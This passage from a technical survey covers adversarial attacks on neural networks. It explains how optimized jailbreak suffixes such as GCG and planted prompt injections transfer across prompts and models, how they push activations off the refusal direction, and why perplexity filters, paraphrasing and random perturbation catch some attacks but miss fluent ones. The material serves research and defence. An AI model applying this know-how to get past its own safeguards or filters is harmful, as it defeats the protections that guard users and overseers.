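Gorton and Lewis could not directly set the amount of superposition in a realistic network, so they compared versions of ResNet18, a standard image classifier, that other researchers had adversarially trained against attacks of different strengths. Nobody knows the full list of features in such a network, so they used the reconstruction error of sparse autoencoders as a proxy for superposition. An autoencoder limited to a fixed number of features at a time should have higher error if the network has more features active or packs them more tightly. The more robust networks had lower error.

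Gorton and Lewis could not think of anything other than reduced superposition that would lower the error. Another possible explanation is that the activations of robust networks vary along fewer directions, which would make them easier to reconstruct whether or not their features overlap. Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, found that as adversarial training got stronger, more of the variation in a small language model's activations was concentrated in a few directions.

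Gorton and Lewis also counted active autoencoder features. In the last stage of ResNet18, ordinary images activated 126 on average, while images from a multi-step attack activated 351. In earlier layers, the increase was between 12% and 39%. We would expect this if attacks activate many features at once, and it fits their explanation that adversarial images look noisy because the attacker uses many unrelated features. But a simpler one-step attack activated only 128 features in the last stage, and they didn't test random noise of the same size, which might also activate extra features.

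The strongest evidence against a simple link between superposition and vulnerability comes from Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*. They also used autoencoders, but estimated the number of features from how evenly the network uses them. If $p_i$ is feature $i$'s share of the total activation, the effective number of features is

$$F = e^{-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i}$$

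Four features with equal shares give $F = 4$. If one of them has 70% of the activation and the others 10% each, $F$ is about 2.6.

Adversarial training sometimes increased this number. It as much as doubled on tasks with two classes but fell by up to 60% on tasks with ten. In ResNet-18 trained on the ten classes of CIFAR-10, it fell by up to half in the early layers but rose as much as fourfold in the deep ones. The increase in the deep layers disappeared when the researchers made the network a quarter as wide. They conclude that networks become robust by adding features if they have spare capacity and by dropping features if they don't.

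The two ResNet results may be compatible. Gorton and Lewis used networks trained on ImageNet, whose 1,000 classes leave less spare capacity than the ten in CIFAR-10. A higher $F$ also doesn't necessarily mean more harmful interference, because it measures how many features the network uses, not how their directions overlap. As the antipodal pairs show, a network can store more features and be less vulnerable if it arranges them well. Still, the finding shows that networks can become robust without storing fewer features.

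#### Changing the width of one layer

Stevinson and colleagues came closer to manipulating superposition in realistic networks. They trained image classifiers with an extra layer just before the final scores and varied its width. These are the results on CIFAR-10:

| Width of the extra layer | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average overlap between class directions | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.23 | 0.12 |
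| Correlation between the overlaps and the attack's effects | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.16 |
| Accuracy on ordinary images | 57.6% | 78.2% | 87.5% | 89.1% |
| Accuracy under attack | 11.5% | 12.9% | 13.4% | 13.8% |

The correlations show that overlap affects what an attack does. In one example, a perturbation that made the network classify a truck as a car also lowered the "horse" score and raised the "ship" score, as the overlaps predicted. This pattern weakened as the layer got wider.

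However, the networks' vulnerability to attack hardly changed. Stevinson and colleagues take this as evidence that adversarial vulnerability isn't just a result of low capacity, since accuracy on images with ordinary blur or noise did fall in the narrower networks. The result also counts against overlap in the final layer as the main cause, because attacks remained about as effective even though the average overlap fell by about four fifths from the narrowest layer to the widest. Relative to accuracy on ordinary images, the widest network did slightly worse under attack than the narrowest. Interference in earlier layers could still be responsible, because the experiment did not control it.

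The explanation of transfer also has a gap. When the researchers started from a model already trained on millions of other photographs, it classified CIFAR-10 almost perfectly, but its class directions were about equally far apart and their order differed randomly from run to run. If attacks transfer between such models, a shared arrangement in the final layer is unlikely to be the reason.

### Explanations that need no superposition

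The classifier in the dog-and-cat example uses only one feature, so no features can overlap, yet tiny changes to the input still reverse its answer. This is essentially the linear hypothesis, which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues proposed in 2015. Networks behave roughly linearly over small distances, so thousands of small changes to an input can add up to a large change in the output.

Other theories rely on geometry. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a classifier that makes few errors can still have one close to almost every input. Boundaries between classes also tend to be nearly flat around real images, so the shortest path across one is nearly a straight line, which a gradient search can easily find. Another proposal is that low-rank weight matrices, which pass signals along only a limited number of directions, can amplify some of those directions much more than others, so a small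 change along a strongly amplified direction has a large effect.

Stevinson and colleagues think their account complements these theories. Under the linear hypothesis, small changes add up, and the arrangement of features would determine which changes add up to a particular error. Their example with three classes shows that two networks of the same rank can require different attacks. But the example doesn't show how large an attack must be, which could still depend mainly on amplification. They suggest that attacks exploit whichever weakness needs the smallest change, so superposition may matter most in networks with little capacity.

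Shi and colleagues similarly conclude that controlled examples link shared directions to vulnerability, but that we don't yet know how common this mechanism is in deep networks or whether it is necessary. A decisive experiment would change superposition throughout a realistic network while keeping its data and accuracy the same, then measure how vulnerable the network is. Bereska and colleagues propose trying this with architectures that limit superposition.

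### Evidence from language models

There appears to be no direct test of this kind on a language model as of late 2026. The closest is Elimadi's study of GPT-2 Small, which compares two versions of the model trained further on the same billion tokens, one of them under attack. Both versions still chose the correct name in over 99% of sentences that mention two people, but the version trained under attack activated 1,196 autoencoder features on this task, compared with 1,612 for the ordinary one. The autoencoder's error was also 2.65% lower for the version trained under attack. Reduced superposition would produce both results, but the study didn't vary superposition itself. The attacks also moved token embeddings to points that need not match any real token, so the results may not apply to optimized strings.

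*Signal in the Noise* (Gong, Lai and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence that interference can affect a language model's output. In two small models, the researchers looked for pairs of features with unrelated meanings but overlapping directions. Pushing activations along one feature shifted the model's predictions towards the other, and the effect was larger for pairs with more overlap. But the amount of overlap made little difference when they chose the push by a different method. Because the researchers edited activations directly, the experiments don't show that a search over tokens would find and use the same overlaps.

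An attacker has much less control when using text than in the worked example. Each token activates several features at once, so the attacker can't raise forty chosen features by 0.05 each without changing others. Cardoso and colleagues' searches suggest that a feature rarely becomes strongly active unless its usual content is present. Interference is therefore a more plausible explanation when a weak activation is enough to change the output, for example when two possible next tokens are almost equally likely.

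### Real features that overlap by accident

Interference makes it harder to distinguish using a model's features from exploiting its artifacts. In the worked example, the target and the forty other features are all real, and the network learned them because they help with ordinary inputs. The attack works only because their directions happen to overlap. Someone with a correct label for every active feature would see forty unrelated concepts, which wouldn't explain the output.

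The overlap can reflect real similarities between classes. In the image classifiers that Stevinson and colleagues trained from scratch, similar classes such as cats and dogs ended up with similar directions. A perturbation that exploits this overlap may therefore carry some real information about the target class, which could help explain why classifiers learned to recognise real frogs from apparently mislabelled photographs.

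Retraining a network from different random weights can help distinguish these cases. Overlaps that depend on the starting weights should change, and attacks that rely on them should fail on the new network, as Nakkiran's specially built perturbations did. Overlaps that come from the data should reappear, but they don't necessarily reflect similar meanings. Two unrelated features that rarely occur together can share dimensions without adding much error, so the same overlap can appear in every network trained on that data.

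## Why do some optimized strings work on other prompts and other models?

Retraining a network from new random weights can show which of its weaknesses are due to chance. Trying an optimized string on a different model is a rougher version of that test. Models from two companies have different weights, usually have different tokenizers, and may have activations with different numbers of dimensions. A string optimized on one model shouldn't work on the other unless the two have something in common.

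Transfer to other prompts on the same model is easier to explain than transfer to other models, because a quirk of one network could affect every prompt it processes. Still, if a suffix found for one topic also works for dozens of others, it can't depend on that topic.

### The dispute over universality

In 2023, Zou and colleagues reported both kinds of transfer. They optimized one suffix on 25 harmful requests and tested it on 100 new ones, where it succeeded 98% of the time on Vicuna-7B and 84% on Llama 2 7B. They also optimized suffixes on Vicuna and Guanaco, another family of open chat models, and tried them on the commercial models of the time with 388 requests:

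| Model | Request alone | With one suffix | With at least one of several suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 29.1% | 46.9% |
| Claude 1 | 0.0% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0.0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| PaLM 2 | 0.0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |

The last column counts a request as a success if any of the suffixes worked, so a single suffix has a lower success rate than that column shows. Success on other models also began to fall late in the search, presumably because the later steps mostly fitted the suffix to the models it was optimized on.

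A year later, Meade, Patel and Reddy repeated three of these searches and tried the resulting suffixes on 13 open models (*Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, 2024). Some worked on Guanaco 7B and MPT 7B. On average, the suffixes did not increase harmful answers from Llama 2 7B, Gemma 7B or one version of Starling 7B.

The two studies don't contradict each other. Meade and colleagues reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5, though they saw little transfer to GPT-4. They also counted successes more strictly, using a model that classifies whether a reply is harmful, whereas they note that the earlier study searched replies for particular strings. The scoring method can greatly change the measured success rate. In *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025), GCG's success rate on Llama 3.2 1B was 68.7% when the researchers checked for stock refusal phrases,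 but 39.9% when GPT-4o judged the replies.

Meade and colleagues were surprised that suffixes didn't transfer even between the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2. But the suffixes they optimized on the 13B version hardly worked on that model itself, raising the rate of harmful answers by an average of 4 percentage points. We can't learn anything about transfer from suffixes that fail on the model they were optimized on.

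The word "universal" caused some of the disagreement. Zou and colleagues used it mainly for suffixes that work on many requests, while Meade and colleagues, whose paper appeared in a journal as *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models* (2025), disputed that suffixes work on many models. Both groups found that suffixes transfer across requests. In Meade and colleagues' tests on models that had learned to refuse only by imitating example answers, suffixes optimized on 25 requests also worked on requests from different areas, such as hate speech. Suffixes that work at all seem to transfer often across prompts but inconsistently across models.

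### Transfer to more recent models

*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) tested transfer in prompt injection, where an attacker plants an instruction in something an AI agent will read while working, such as an email. The researchers surrounded plainly worded instructions with tokens optimized on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and kept only the strings that worked on that model at least some of the time. These strings succeeded in 48% to 61% of attempts on Qwen3-4B and in 22% to 36% on three larger Qwen models. They succeeded less than 2% of the time on GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and up to 7.7% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

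This looks like transfer within a family and almost none outside it, but both results have other possible explanations. On Qwen3-4B, the bare instruction worked 20% to 25% of the time in two of the four test environments, so some of the success on the larger Qwen models may come from the instruction rather than the optimized tokens. GPT-5 also resists injections in general. Even readable ones optimized directly against it succeeded less than 5% of the time, so the Qwen strings could fail because GPT-5 is hard to attack, even if the two models have a lot in common.

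The same problem affects any comparison of old and new models. *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* reports that GCG succeeded only 4.0% of the time on GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, even when the search ran on that model. Companies also add separate safeguards around their models. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, found that most of 28 known jailbreaks rarely got past the safeguards on recent Claude models, although one automated attack got past them on many questions and several models.

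### What a transferable suffix does to activations

In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) studied transfer across prompts on a much larger scale, using the chat models Qwen 2.5 3B, Vicuna 13B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.2 1B. For each model, they took 100 harmful requests and ran GCG 100 times per request with different random seeds, which gave 10,000 suffixes. They then tried every suffix on the 99 requests it wasn't optimized for, or 990,000 pairs per model. Another language model judged the replies and agreed with a human checker on 98.65% of a sample of 2,000.

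Some requests were vulnerable to many suffixes, and some suffixes worked on many requests. A suffix could even fail on the request it was optimized for but work on others.

Ball and colleagues found that suffixes transfer only slightly better between requests with similar meanings. They measured similarity both with the model's own activations and with a separate model that represents the meaning of sentences. Similarity explained at most 4.8% of the variance in success by the first measure and at most 0.6% by the second.

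This is evidence against the suffixes working through content related to the subject of the request, but they could still work through other content. An instruction about how to begin a reply, for example, would suit a request on any subject, and Zou and colleagues noticed recognizable fragments of such instructions in some of their suffixes.

#### Three measurements

Ball and colleagues then measured three quantities relative to the refusal direction. With $\hat r$, $h_{\text{plain}}$ and $h_{\text{suffix}}$ as before, these are:

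$$c = \hat r^{\top} h_{\text{plain}}$$

$$d = \hat r^{\top}\big(h_{\text{plain}} - h_{\text{suffix}}\big)$$

$$o = \big\lVert\, h_{\text{suffix}} - h_{\text{plain}} + d\,\hat r \,\big\rVert$$

Refusal connectivity, $c$, is how far the plain request's activation lies along the refusal direction. Suffix push, $d$, is how much the suffix reduces $c$. Orthogonal shift, $o$, is how far the suffix moves the activation perpendicular to the refusal direction.

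In the earlier two-dimensional example, $\hat r$ is (0.8, 0.6), and a request with the activation (6, 2) has a refusal connectivity of 6. If a suffix changes the activation to (2, 1), which lies 2.2 units along $\hat r$, the push is 6 − 2.2 = 3.8. The total change is (−4, −1). Adding back 3.8 × (0.8, 0.6) leaves (−0.96, 1.28), whose length, 1.6, is the orthogonal shift. A different suffix might change the activation to (4.2, 4.4), which also lies 6 units along $\hat r$, so the push is zero and the entire change is an orthogonal shift of 3.

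#### The regression

To find out which quantities predict success, Ball and colleagues fitted a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of measurements into a probability $p$:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 c + \beta_2 d + \beta_3 o + \dots$$

The omitted terms are products of pairs of these quantities, plus adjustments for each request and suffix, because some succeed more often than the measurements predict. The researchers rescaled each quantity to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so the coefficients are comparable:

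| | Qwen 2.5 3B | Vicuna 13B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal connectivity | −1.29 | −4.85 | −1.38 | −0.18 (not significant) |
| Suffix push | 3.05 | 3.45 | 3.61 | 1.06 |
| Orthogonal shift | 0.29 | −0.78 | −0.28 | 0.53 |
| Variance explained by the measurements | 69% | 50% | 59% | 19% |

Suffix push has the largest coefficient in every model except Vicuna, where refusal connectivity matters more. On Qwen, a suffix with average values has about a 3% chance of working on a typical request. If its push is one standard deviation above average, the chance rises to about 39%. On Llama 3.2, the same increase raises the chance only from about 0.1% to 0.4%.

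The role of orthogonal shift is less clear. When Ball and colleagues tested each quantity alone, a larger orthogonal shift was associated with more success in all four models. In the joint regression, its coefficient was small, and it was negative for Vicuna and Llama 2. Suffixes that move activations a long way probably tend to move them both along the refusal direction and at right angles to it, so testing orthogonal shift alone would attribute some of push's effect to it.

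These results help explain why suffixes so often transfer across prompts. If a model uses much the same refusal direction for every harmful request, a suffix that lowers activation along that direction doesn't need to be tailored to each request. This agrees with Ben-Tov and colleagues' finding that more universal suffixes dominate the template tokens more strongly.

However, a large push may again be a side effect of whatever makes the model comply. The regression also leaves much of the variance unexplained, especially for Llama 3.2. Adding the adjustments for individual requests and suffixes raises the explained variance to 66–87%, so requests and suffixes differ in ways the three measurements don't capture.

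The researchers also tried interventions, and the results modestly support a causal role. When they reworded requests, versions that lay further along the refusal direction were harder to attack, but the correlations were only −0.08 for Qwen and −0.18 for Llama 3.2. Rewarding larger shifts during the search also made suffixes slightly more successful on Llama 3.2.

#### Lopsided transfer between models

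Ball and colleagues also tested suffixes across models and found that those from Llama 3.2 transferred to Qwen considerably better than those from Qwen did to Llama 3.2. The regression for transfer to Qwen resembled the one within Qwen, with a positive coefficient for push and a negative one for refusal connectivity. For transfer to Llama 3.2, so few suffixes worked that no coefficient was significant.

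Similarity alone can't produce this asymmetry, because the similarity between Llama 3.2 and Qwen is the same in both directions. The target's resistance to attacks must also matter, and perhaps so does how strong a suffix has to be to work on its source model. A search on a resistant model has to find a string with a large effect, which may be more than enough for a less resistant model. Evil twins also transferred better from larger Pythia models to smaller ones than from smaller to larger.

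### What do the models share?

#### Training data

Zou and colleagues suggested that their suffixes worked so well on GPT-3.5 because Vicuna's developers had trained it on ChatGPT's answers. Training one model on another's output is called distillation, and earlier work had found that adversarial images transfer well between distilled image classifiers. To test their explanation, Zou and colleagues proposed distilling other commercial models and checking whether transfer improves.

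*Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) describes a similar test on open models. In each of three student-teacher pairs, the researchers trained the student on the teacher's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions. They mixed in the student's own refusals of harmful requests to preserve its safety training. Afterwards, the student's activations were more similar to the teacher's, and jailbreaks that worked on the student, both readable ones and GCG suffixes, were more likely to work on the teacher.

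So sharing data can increase transfer, even if none of it concerns harmful requests. The experiment doesn't show how, because distillation changes both the student's answers, making them more like the teacher's, and the student's activations, and either change could be responsible. Transfer didn't closely follow the measured similarity during training, which the researchers attribute partly to measuring similarity at only one layer.

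Sharing training data may not be enough for transfer. *Snare* (2026) reports that suffixes optimized on a model stopped working entirely after the researchers added a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra trained weights, even though nearly everything the two versions had learned was the same. But the adapter was part of a defence, and suffixes optimized on the adapted model didn't work on it either, so the adapter may just have made the model harder to attack.

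#### Safety training

Models could also refuse in similar ways, because many developers teach refusal with similar methods and examples. A string that weakens refusal in one model might then weaken it in others.

Meade and colleagues' results show that a model's training method affects how vulnerable it is to optimized suffixes. Some of the models they tested had undergone preference training, which teaches a model to favor better answers over worse ones, while others had only learned to imitate example answers. The researchers made one of the imitation-trained models by training the base version of Llama 2 7B on answers from Llama 2 7B Chat, which had undergone preference training. Without a suffix, this copy gave harmful answers to only 0.2% of requests across five test sets. Although it started from the same base as the chat model and refused nearly the same requests, it was much easier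 to attack with optimized suffixes.

This is evidence about how easily a model gives in to attacks, not about whether *similar* safety training causes transfer. Testing that would require training models with different data to refuse in the same way, and models with the same data to refuse in different ways. The distillation experiment weakly suggests that similar safety training isn't the main factor, since transfer increased even though the student learned no refusals from the teacher.

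#### The arrangement of features

Stevinson and colleagues found that attacks transferred between small networks when correlations in the data made them arrange their features alike. To look for something similar in language models, researchers need a way to compare activations that have different numbers of dimensions. Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues (2026), in *AnchorRep*, use centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares how two models place the same prompts relative to each other:

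$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\langle K_1, K_2\rangle}{\lVert K_1\rVert\,\lVert K_2\rVert}$$

Each $K$ is a table of dot products between the activations for every pair of prompts, after subtracting the average activation. CKA is in effect the cosine between the two tables. It is 1 if both models place the prompts in the same pattern, even if one pattern is rotated.

Within model families, GCG suffixes transferred much more between models with higher CKA on harmful prompts (rank correlation 0.91). Across families, they transferred somewhat less between models with higher CKA (−0.34). Three other similarity measures gave the same pattern. Wertheizer and colleagues take these results as a sign that shared geometry underlies transfer, but the negative correlations don't fit this explanation well. Models in the same family often also share training data, a tokenizer and safety training, any of which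 could produce the high correlation within families.

*Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* tested 33 kinds of jailbreak on 20 models. Jailbreaks transferred better when they worked well on the source model and when the two models had similar activations on harmless prompts. Prompts that assign a persona transferred far more often than prompts written in a cipher. The paper suggests that natural-language attacks use representations that models share, while ciphers rely on quirks of individual models, though a cipher also fails on any model that can't decode it.

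Wertheizer and colleagues tried to break the connection by training five models to make their activations on harmful prompts less similar to those of another model. On Mistral 7B, this reduced the success of transferred suffixes from 36% to 1.1%. But the training also rewarded activations that pointed along the refusal direction, which could have protected the model by itself. Attacks optimized directly on the defended models also succeeded less often than before in 21 of 25 combinations of attack and model. Removing only what the models had in common should not have weakened these attacks, so the defended models seem to have become harder to attack in general.

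Even a perfect match in behavior doesn't require a matching arrangement inside. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, prove this for a simple case with two networks that compute the same function. The first turns an input into an activation $\phi(x)$ and reads its output along a direction $w$. The second transforms the activation with an invertible matrix $Q$ and adjusts its reading to compensate:

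$$f(x) = w^{\top}\phi(x) = (Q^{\top}w)^{\top}\,\big(Q^{-1}\phi(x)\big)$$

Suppose the first network represents an input as (3, 1) and outputs the first number, 3. The second network's representations are rotated by a quarter turn, so it represents the same input as (−1, 3) and outputs the second number, which is also 3. If an attacker changes the input so that the first network represents it as (−2, 1), the second represents it as (−1, −2). Both outputs become −2, so the attack transfers. But if the attacker instead adds (−5, 0) directly to each network's activations, the first output falls to −2 while the second stays at 3.

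A rotation doesn't change CKA, but the proof also allows transformations that stretch some directions more than others, and these can change CKA. Transfer therefore doesn't require a high CKA.

Gupta and colleagues found the same contrast in real networks. They trained ten image classifiers that differed only in their random seeds. Perturbations to the images transferred between classifiers, but perturbations to the classifiers' activations mostly did not. In language models, optimized vectors inserted in place of token embeddings hardly transferred. The researchers also tested text suffixes on models that accept both text and images. Success rates on models not used in the search ranged from 0% to 100%, and tended to be higher when the models shared an underlying language model. Sharing an image component made little difference.

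The failure of inserted vectors to transfer is unsurprising, because the same list of numbers can represent different things in two models. A string of tokens avoids this problem because each model converts it into its own activations. The string transfers as long as the models respond to it similarly. They could do so because both extract the same content from it, because it weakens refusal in both, or because training on similar text gave both the same accidental overlaps between features.

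## What does filtering out unreadable text catch, and what does it miss?

Hardly anyone types strings like the ones a search produces, so one simple defence is to check how improbable a text is before the model answers it. The usual measure is perplexity. A language model gives each token $x_i$ a probability based on the tokens before it, and for a text of $n$ tokens the perplexity is

$$\mathrm{PPL}(x) = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\Big)$$

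If a model gives four tokens the probabilities 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, their product is 1/64, and the perplexity is the fourth root of 64, or about 2.8. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among about 2.8 equally likely tokens. If each token had a probability of 0.0001 instead, the perplexity would be 10,000.

Perplexity depends on how usual the wording is, which can have little to do with its meaning. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) gives an example using GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. Changing "This film is good" to "This film is bad" reverses the meaning but raises perplexity only from 137 to 237, while misspelling the original as "This film is goodd" raises it to 1,045.

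### The first filters

A perplexity filter flags any prompt whose perplexity is above a threshold. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023) tested this kind of filter on harmful requests with 20-token GCG suffixes. The threshold was the highest perplexity of any of the requests alone, so no request would be flagged without a suffix. The filter caught every suffix on four open chat models and 99% on a fifth.

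This kind of filter can miss a suffix that follows long readable text. Suppose 80 tokens with a probability of 0.1 each come before 20 tokens with a probability of 0.0001 each. The perplexity of the last 20 tokens is 10,000, but that of the whole text is only about 40. Jain and colleagues therefore also tested a windowed filter, which scores each stretch of ten tokens separately and flags the prompt if any stretch exceeds the threshold.

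Both filters also flagged harmless prompts. On a standard set of ordinary instructions, the plain filter flagged 6% on average and the windowed one 9%, with a maximum of 16% on one model. Jain and colleagues considered this too many for a service that rejects every flagged prompt.

*Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity* (Alon and Kamfonas, 2023) reports GPT-2 perplexity scores for 1,407 GCG prompts and about 175,000 ordinary ones, to find out which harmless prompts a filter could mistake for attacks. Nearly 90% of the GCG prompts had a perplexity above 1,000, but some ordinary prompts scored ten times higher than the attacks. These were often single words or short phrases that contained code, mathematics, misspellings, unusual symbols or languages other than English.

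GCG prompts are long because they contain a complete request and a suffix, while the ordinary prompts with the highest perplexity tend to be short. Alon and Kamfonas therefore trained a classifier on both perplexity and length. On new prompts, it caught 355 of 359 suffix attacks but none of 23 jailbreaks written by people, which have about the same perplexity as other English text.

Even a low false alarm rate can be a problem when attacks are rare. Suppose a service receives a million prompts a day and 100 of them contain an optimized suffix. A filter that catches all 100 and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will flag about 10,100 prompts, 99% of them harmless.

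*Broken-Token* (2025) proposes a filter that takes even less compute. It needs only a tokenizer and measures the average number of characters per token. Tokenizers have single tokens only for strings that were common in the data used to build them, so text in a cipher breaks up into many short tokens. The filter should work better against ciphers than against optimized strings, because the search that produces those strings can pick long tokens from the vocabulary.

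### Rewriting or damaging the prompt

Another option is to change every prompt slightly, in the hope that ordinary requests survive and optimized strings don't. Jain and colleagues tried two versions of this. In one, ChatGPT paraphrased the prompt before the target model received it. In the other, they randomly split tokens into smaller ones, for example "studying" into "study" and "ing". These are the shares of harmful requests that two models answered:

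| | Vicuna 7B | Guanaco 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 5% | 31% |
| With suffix | 79% | 96% |
| With suffix, paraphrased | 5% | 33% |
| With suffix, tokens split | 52% | 52% |

Paraphrasing removed almost all of the suffix's effect, usually because ChatGPT rewrote the request and left the suffix out. But it offers little protection when a model already answers harmful requests without a suffix. Alpaca, for example, answered 95% of them without one, and still answered 88% after paraphrasing. Paraphrasing also lowered the quality of answers to ordinary instructions by roughly 10%, partly because ChatGPT sometimes answered an instruction instead of rewording it.

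Splitting tokens was a weaker defence, but it shows more about how the suffixes work. The attacks succeeded much less often even though the characters were the same, so part of the effect depends on the particular tokens and not on the words a person could make out in the string. The strings may still have content, because splitting also makes ordinary text harder for a model to process. It lowered Vicuna's win rate on ordinary instructions from 54% to 48%.

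Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) showed in *SmoothLLM* that randomly changing 10% of the characters in a GCG suffix could reduce its success rate to below 1%. Changing one letter can turn a token into several different ones, and most optimized strings stop working if they lose a single token. Ordinary requests are more robust because models have seen many typos in training and can usually infer a misspelled word from the words around it.

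SmoothLLM makes $N$ randomly altered copies of a prompt, runs the model on each, and returns a response that agrees with the majority. If the attack fails on each copy with probability $\alpha$, independently of the others, and $N$ is odd, the defence works with probability

$$\sum_{t=\lceil N/2\rceil}^{N}\binom{N}{t}\,\alpha^{t}(1-\alpha)^{N-t}$$

For $\alpha = 0.8$, voting stops the attack 80% of the time with one copy, 94% with five and 99% with eleven. But for $\alpha = 0.3$, it stops the attack 30% of the time with one copy and only 16% with five. Voting therefore helps only against attacks that random changes usually break. It also multiplies the computation needed for each answer, and the changes slightly reduce the model's performance on ordinary tasks.

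Robey and colleagues calculated $\alpha$ by assuming that changing some fixed number of characters always breaks a suffix. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) replaces this assumption with a probability that depends on how fragile suffixes are in practice. This is more realistic, since some of the strings that Cherepanova and Zou tested kept working after losing a token.

### Tests on fluent attacks

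Since 2023, researchers have developed searches for effective suffixes made of fairly ordinary text. Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026), in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, collected 1,012 attacks from five search methods, including GCG, and 1,012 harmless prompts. They chose the harmless prompts, many in other languages, to roughly match the perplexity range of the attacks from three of the more fluent methods.

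On Llama 2 7B, a randomly chosen attack had a higher perplexity than a randomly chosen harmless prompt 46% of the time, so a plain perplexity filter did no better than chance. Matching the harmless prompts to the attacks almost guarantees this result, and a filter would do better on traffic that is mostly plain English. The best windowed filter had an F1 score of 0.74. F1 combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct, and flagging every prompt would already score 0.67 on a set that is half attacks.

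Alshaalan and Rodrigues propose measuring the model's uncertainty about each next token instead of how improbable the actual token was. This uncertainty is the entropy of the model's prediction:

$$H_t = -\sum_{v} p(v \mid x_{<t})\,\log p(v \mid x_{<t})$$

The sum covers every token $v$ in the vocabulary. Their reasoning is that a search can keep its text fluent only where several different tokens would be plausible, and entropy is high in such places. The detector converts each entropy to a score $Z_t$, which is its distance from the typical entropy in the service's own fixed instructions, and keeps a running total:

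$$W_t = \max(0,\; W_{t-1} + Z_t)$$

Scores of 1, −2, 0.5 and −1 keep returning the total to zero, while scores of 1, 1, 1.5 and 1 raise it to 4.5, which may set off an alarm. On Llama 2 7B, this detector had an F1 score of 0.82, and 80% of its alarms came at a token inside the suffix, compared with 17% to 46% for the windowed filters. It did better than the windowed filters on all six models tested.

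Attackers can also write plain sentences. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) tested defences for Google's Gemini 2.0 against instructions planted in data such as a calendar entry. One kind of attack added random-looking tokens to the planted instruction, and two others used a language model to write natural sentences. With a perplexity filter set to flag 1% of harmless texts, the best attack still succeeded more than 90% of the time. Paraphrasing, another defence, helped only a little. The researchers expected the filter to help only against the random-looking tokens.

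### Steering a model with readable text

A planted instruction in plain English still asks for what the attacker wants. Batorski and colleagues' off-topic prompts are a harder case for a filter, because they are fluent and don't state their purpose. Besides looking for prompts that improve test scores, the researchers looked for ones that make a model choose the first answer, answer wrongly or give a particular kind of number. These are the shares of hard science questions on which four models chose the first answer:

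| Model | Told to pick the first answer | Readable off-topic prompt | Mostly gibberish prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 51.1% | 68.2% | 63.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 63.3% | 63.9% | 38.2% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 71.1% | 69.7% | 52.6% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 92.2% | 99.7% | 56.7% |

The readable prompts worked at least about as well as the command in every model. But these prompts were built around themes of coming first, and one phrase that Batorski and colleagues suggested to the model that wrote them, "the initial path is the only path", comes close to restating the command as a metaphor. This similarity to the command would also explain why gibberish was less effective in all four models.

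Readability made no clear difference to how much a prompt improved accuracy. On the same questions, Qwen3.5-27B scored 54.4% with a readable off-topic prompt and 55.2% with a mostly gibberish one, compared with 41.1% with the best standard prompt. A perplexity filter would probably treat the first two prompts very differently, although they improved accuracy by about the same amount. The gibberish prompts kept a few English words about how to answer, which may account for some of the improvement.

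Readable prompts could also make a good model fail. Qwen3.5-27B normally gets about 95% of the questions right on OpenBookQA, a test of elementary science. It got 81% wrong with a prompt built around misdirection, compared with 92% when it was asked directly for wrong answers.

The numerical results are weaker. On school mathematics problems, off-topic prompts led Qwen3.5-27B to give an even number 69% of the time and a prime number 15% of the time, while direct commands got 90% and 66%. On the two smallest models, the off-topic prompts did slightly better than the commands. It's hard to tell how much the prompts steered the models without knowing how often the correct answers are even or prime.

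#### Searching for readable prompts

A language model wrote these prompts as whole sentences, so we would expect them to be fluent. Nando Tezoh and colleagues' experiment is a better test of what makes prompts unreadable, because they changed only the search and kept the model and the target answers the same.

The sampling method starts with a question from a second model, fine-tuned to generate questions from answers. At each step, the method proposes replacing, inserting or deleting a token or two, and it tends to accept changes that make the question and answer more probable together. In a comparison on 371 target answers, a language model rated this method's question the most plausible 329 times, compared with 13 for plain GCG and 6 for GCG with a fluency term.

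The judge's instructions were to consider naturalness and non-English characters, so GCG's strings were unlikely to do well. The readable questions sometimes failed to produce the intended answer. For example, "What is the most racing drivers worldwide today" was meant to produce Sebastian Vettel but produced Lewis Hamilton. On average, though, the readable questions were nearly as effective as questions written by people.

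The starting point explains part of the difference. GCG with the fluency term produced much more fluent results when Nando Tezoh and colleagues started it from a readable question instead of a random string, so the random start had contributed to the gibberish along with the scoring rule.

### Strings that contain no request

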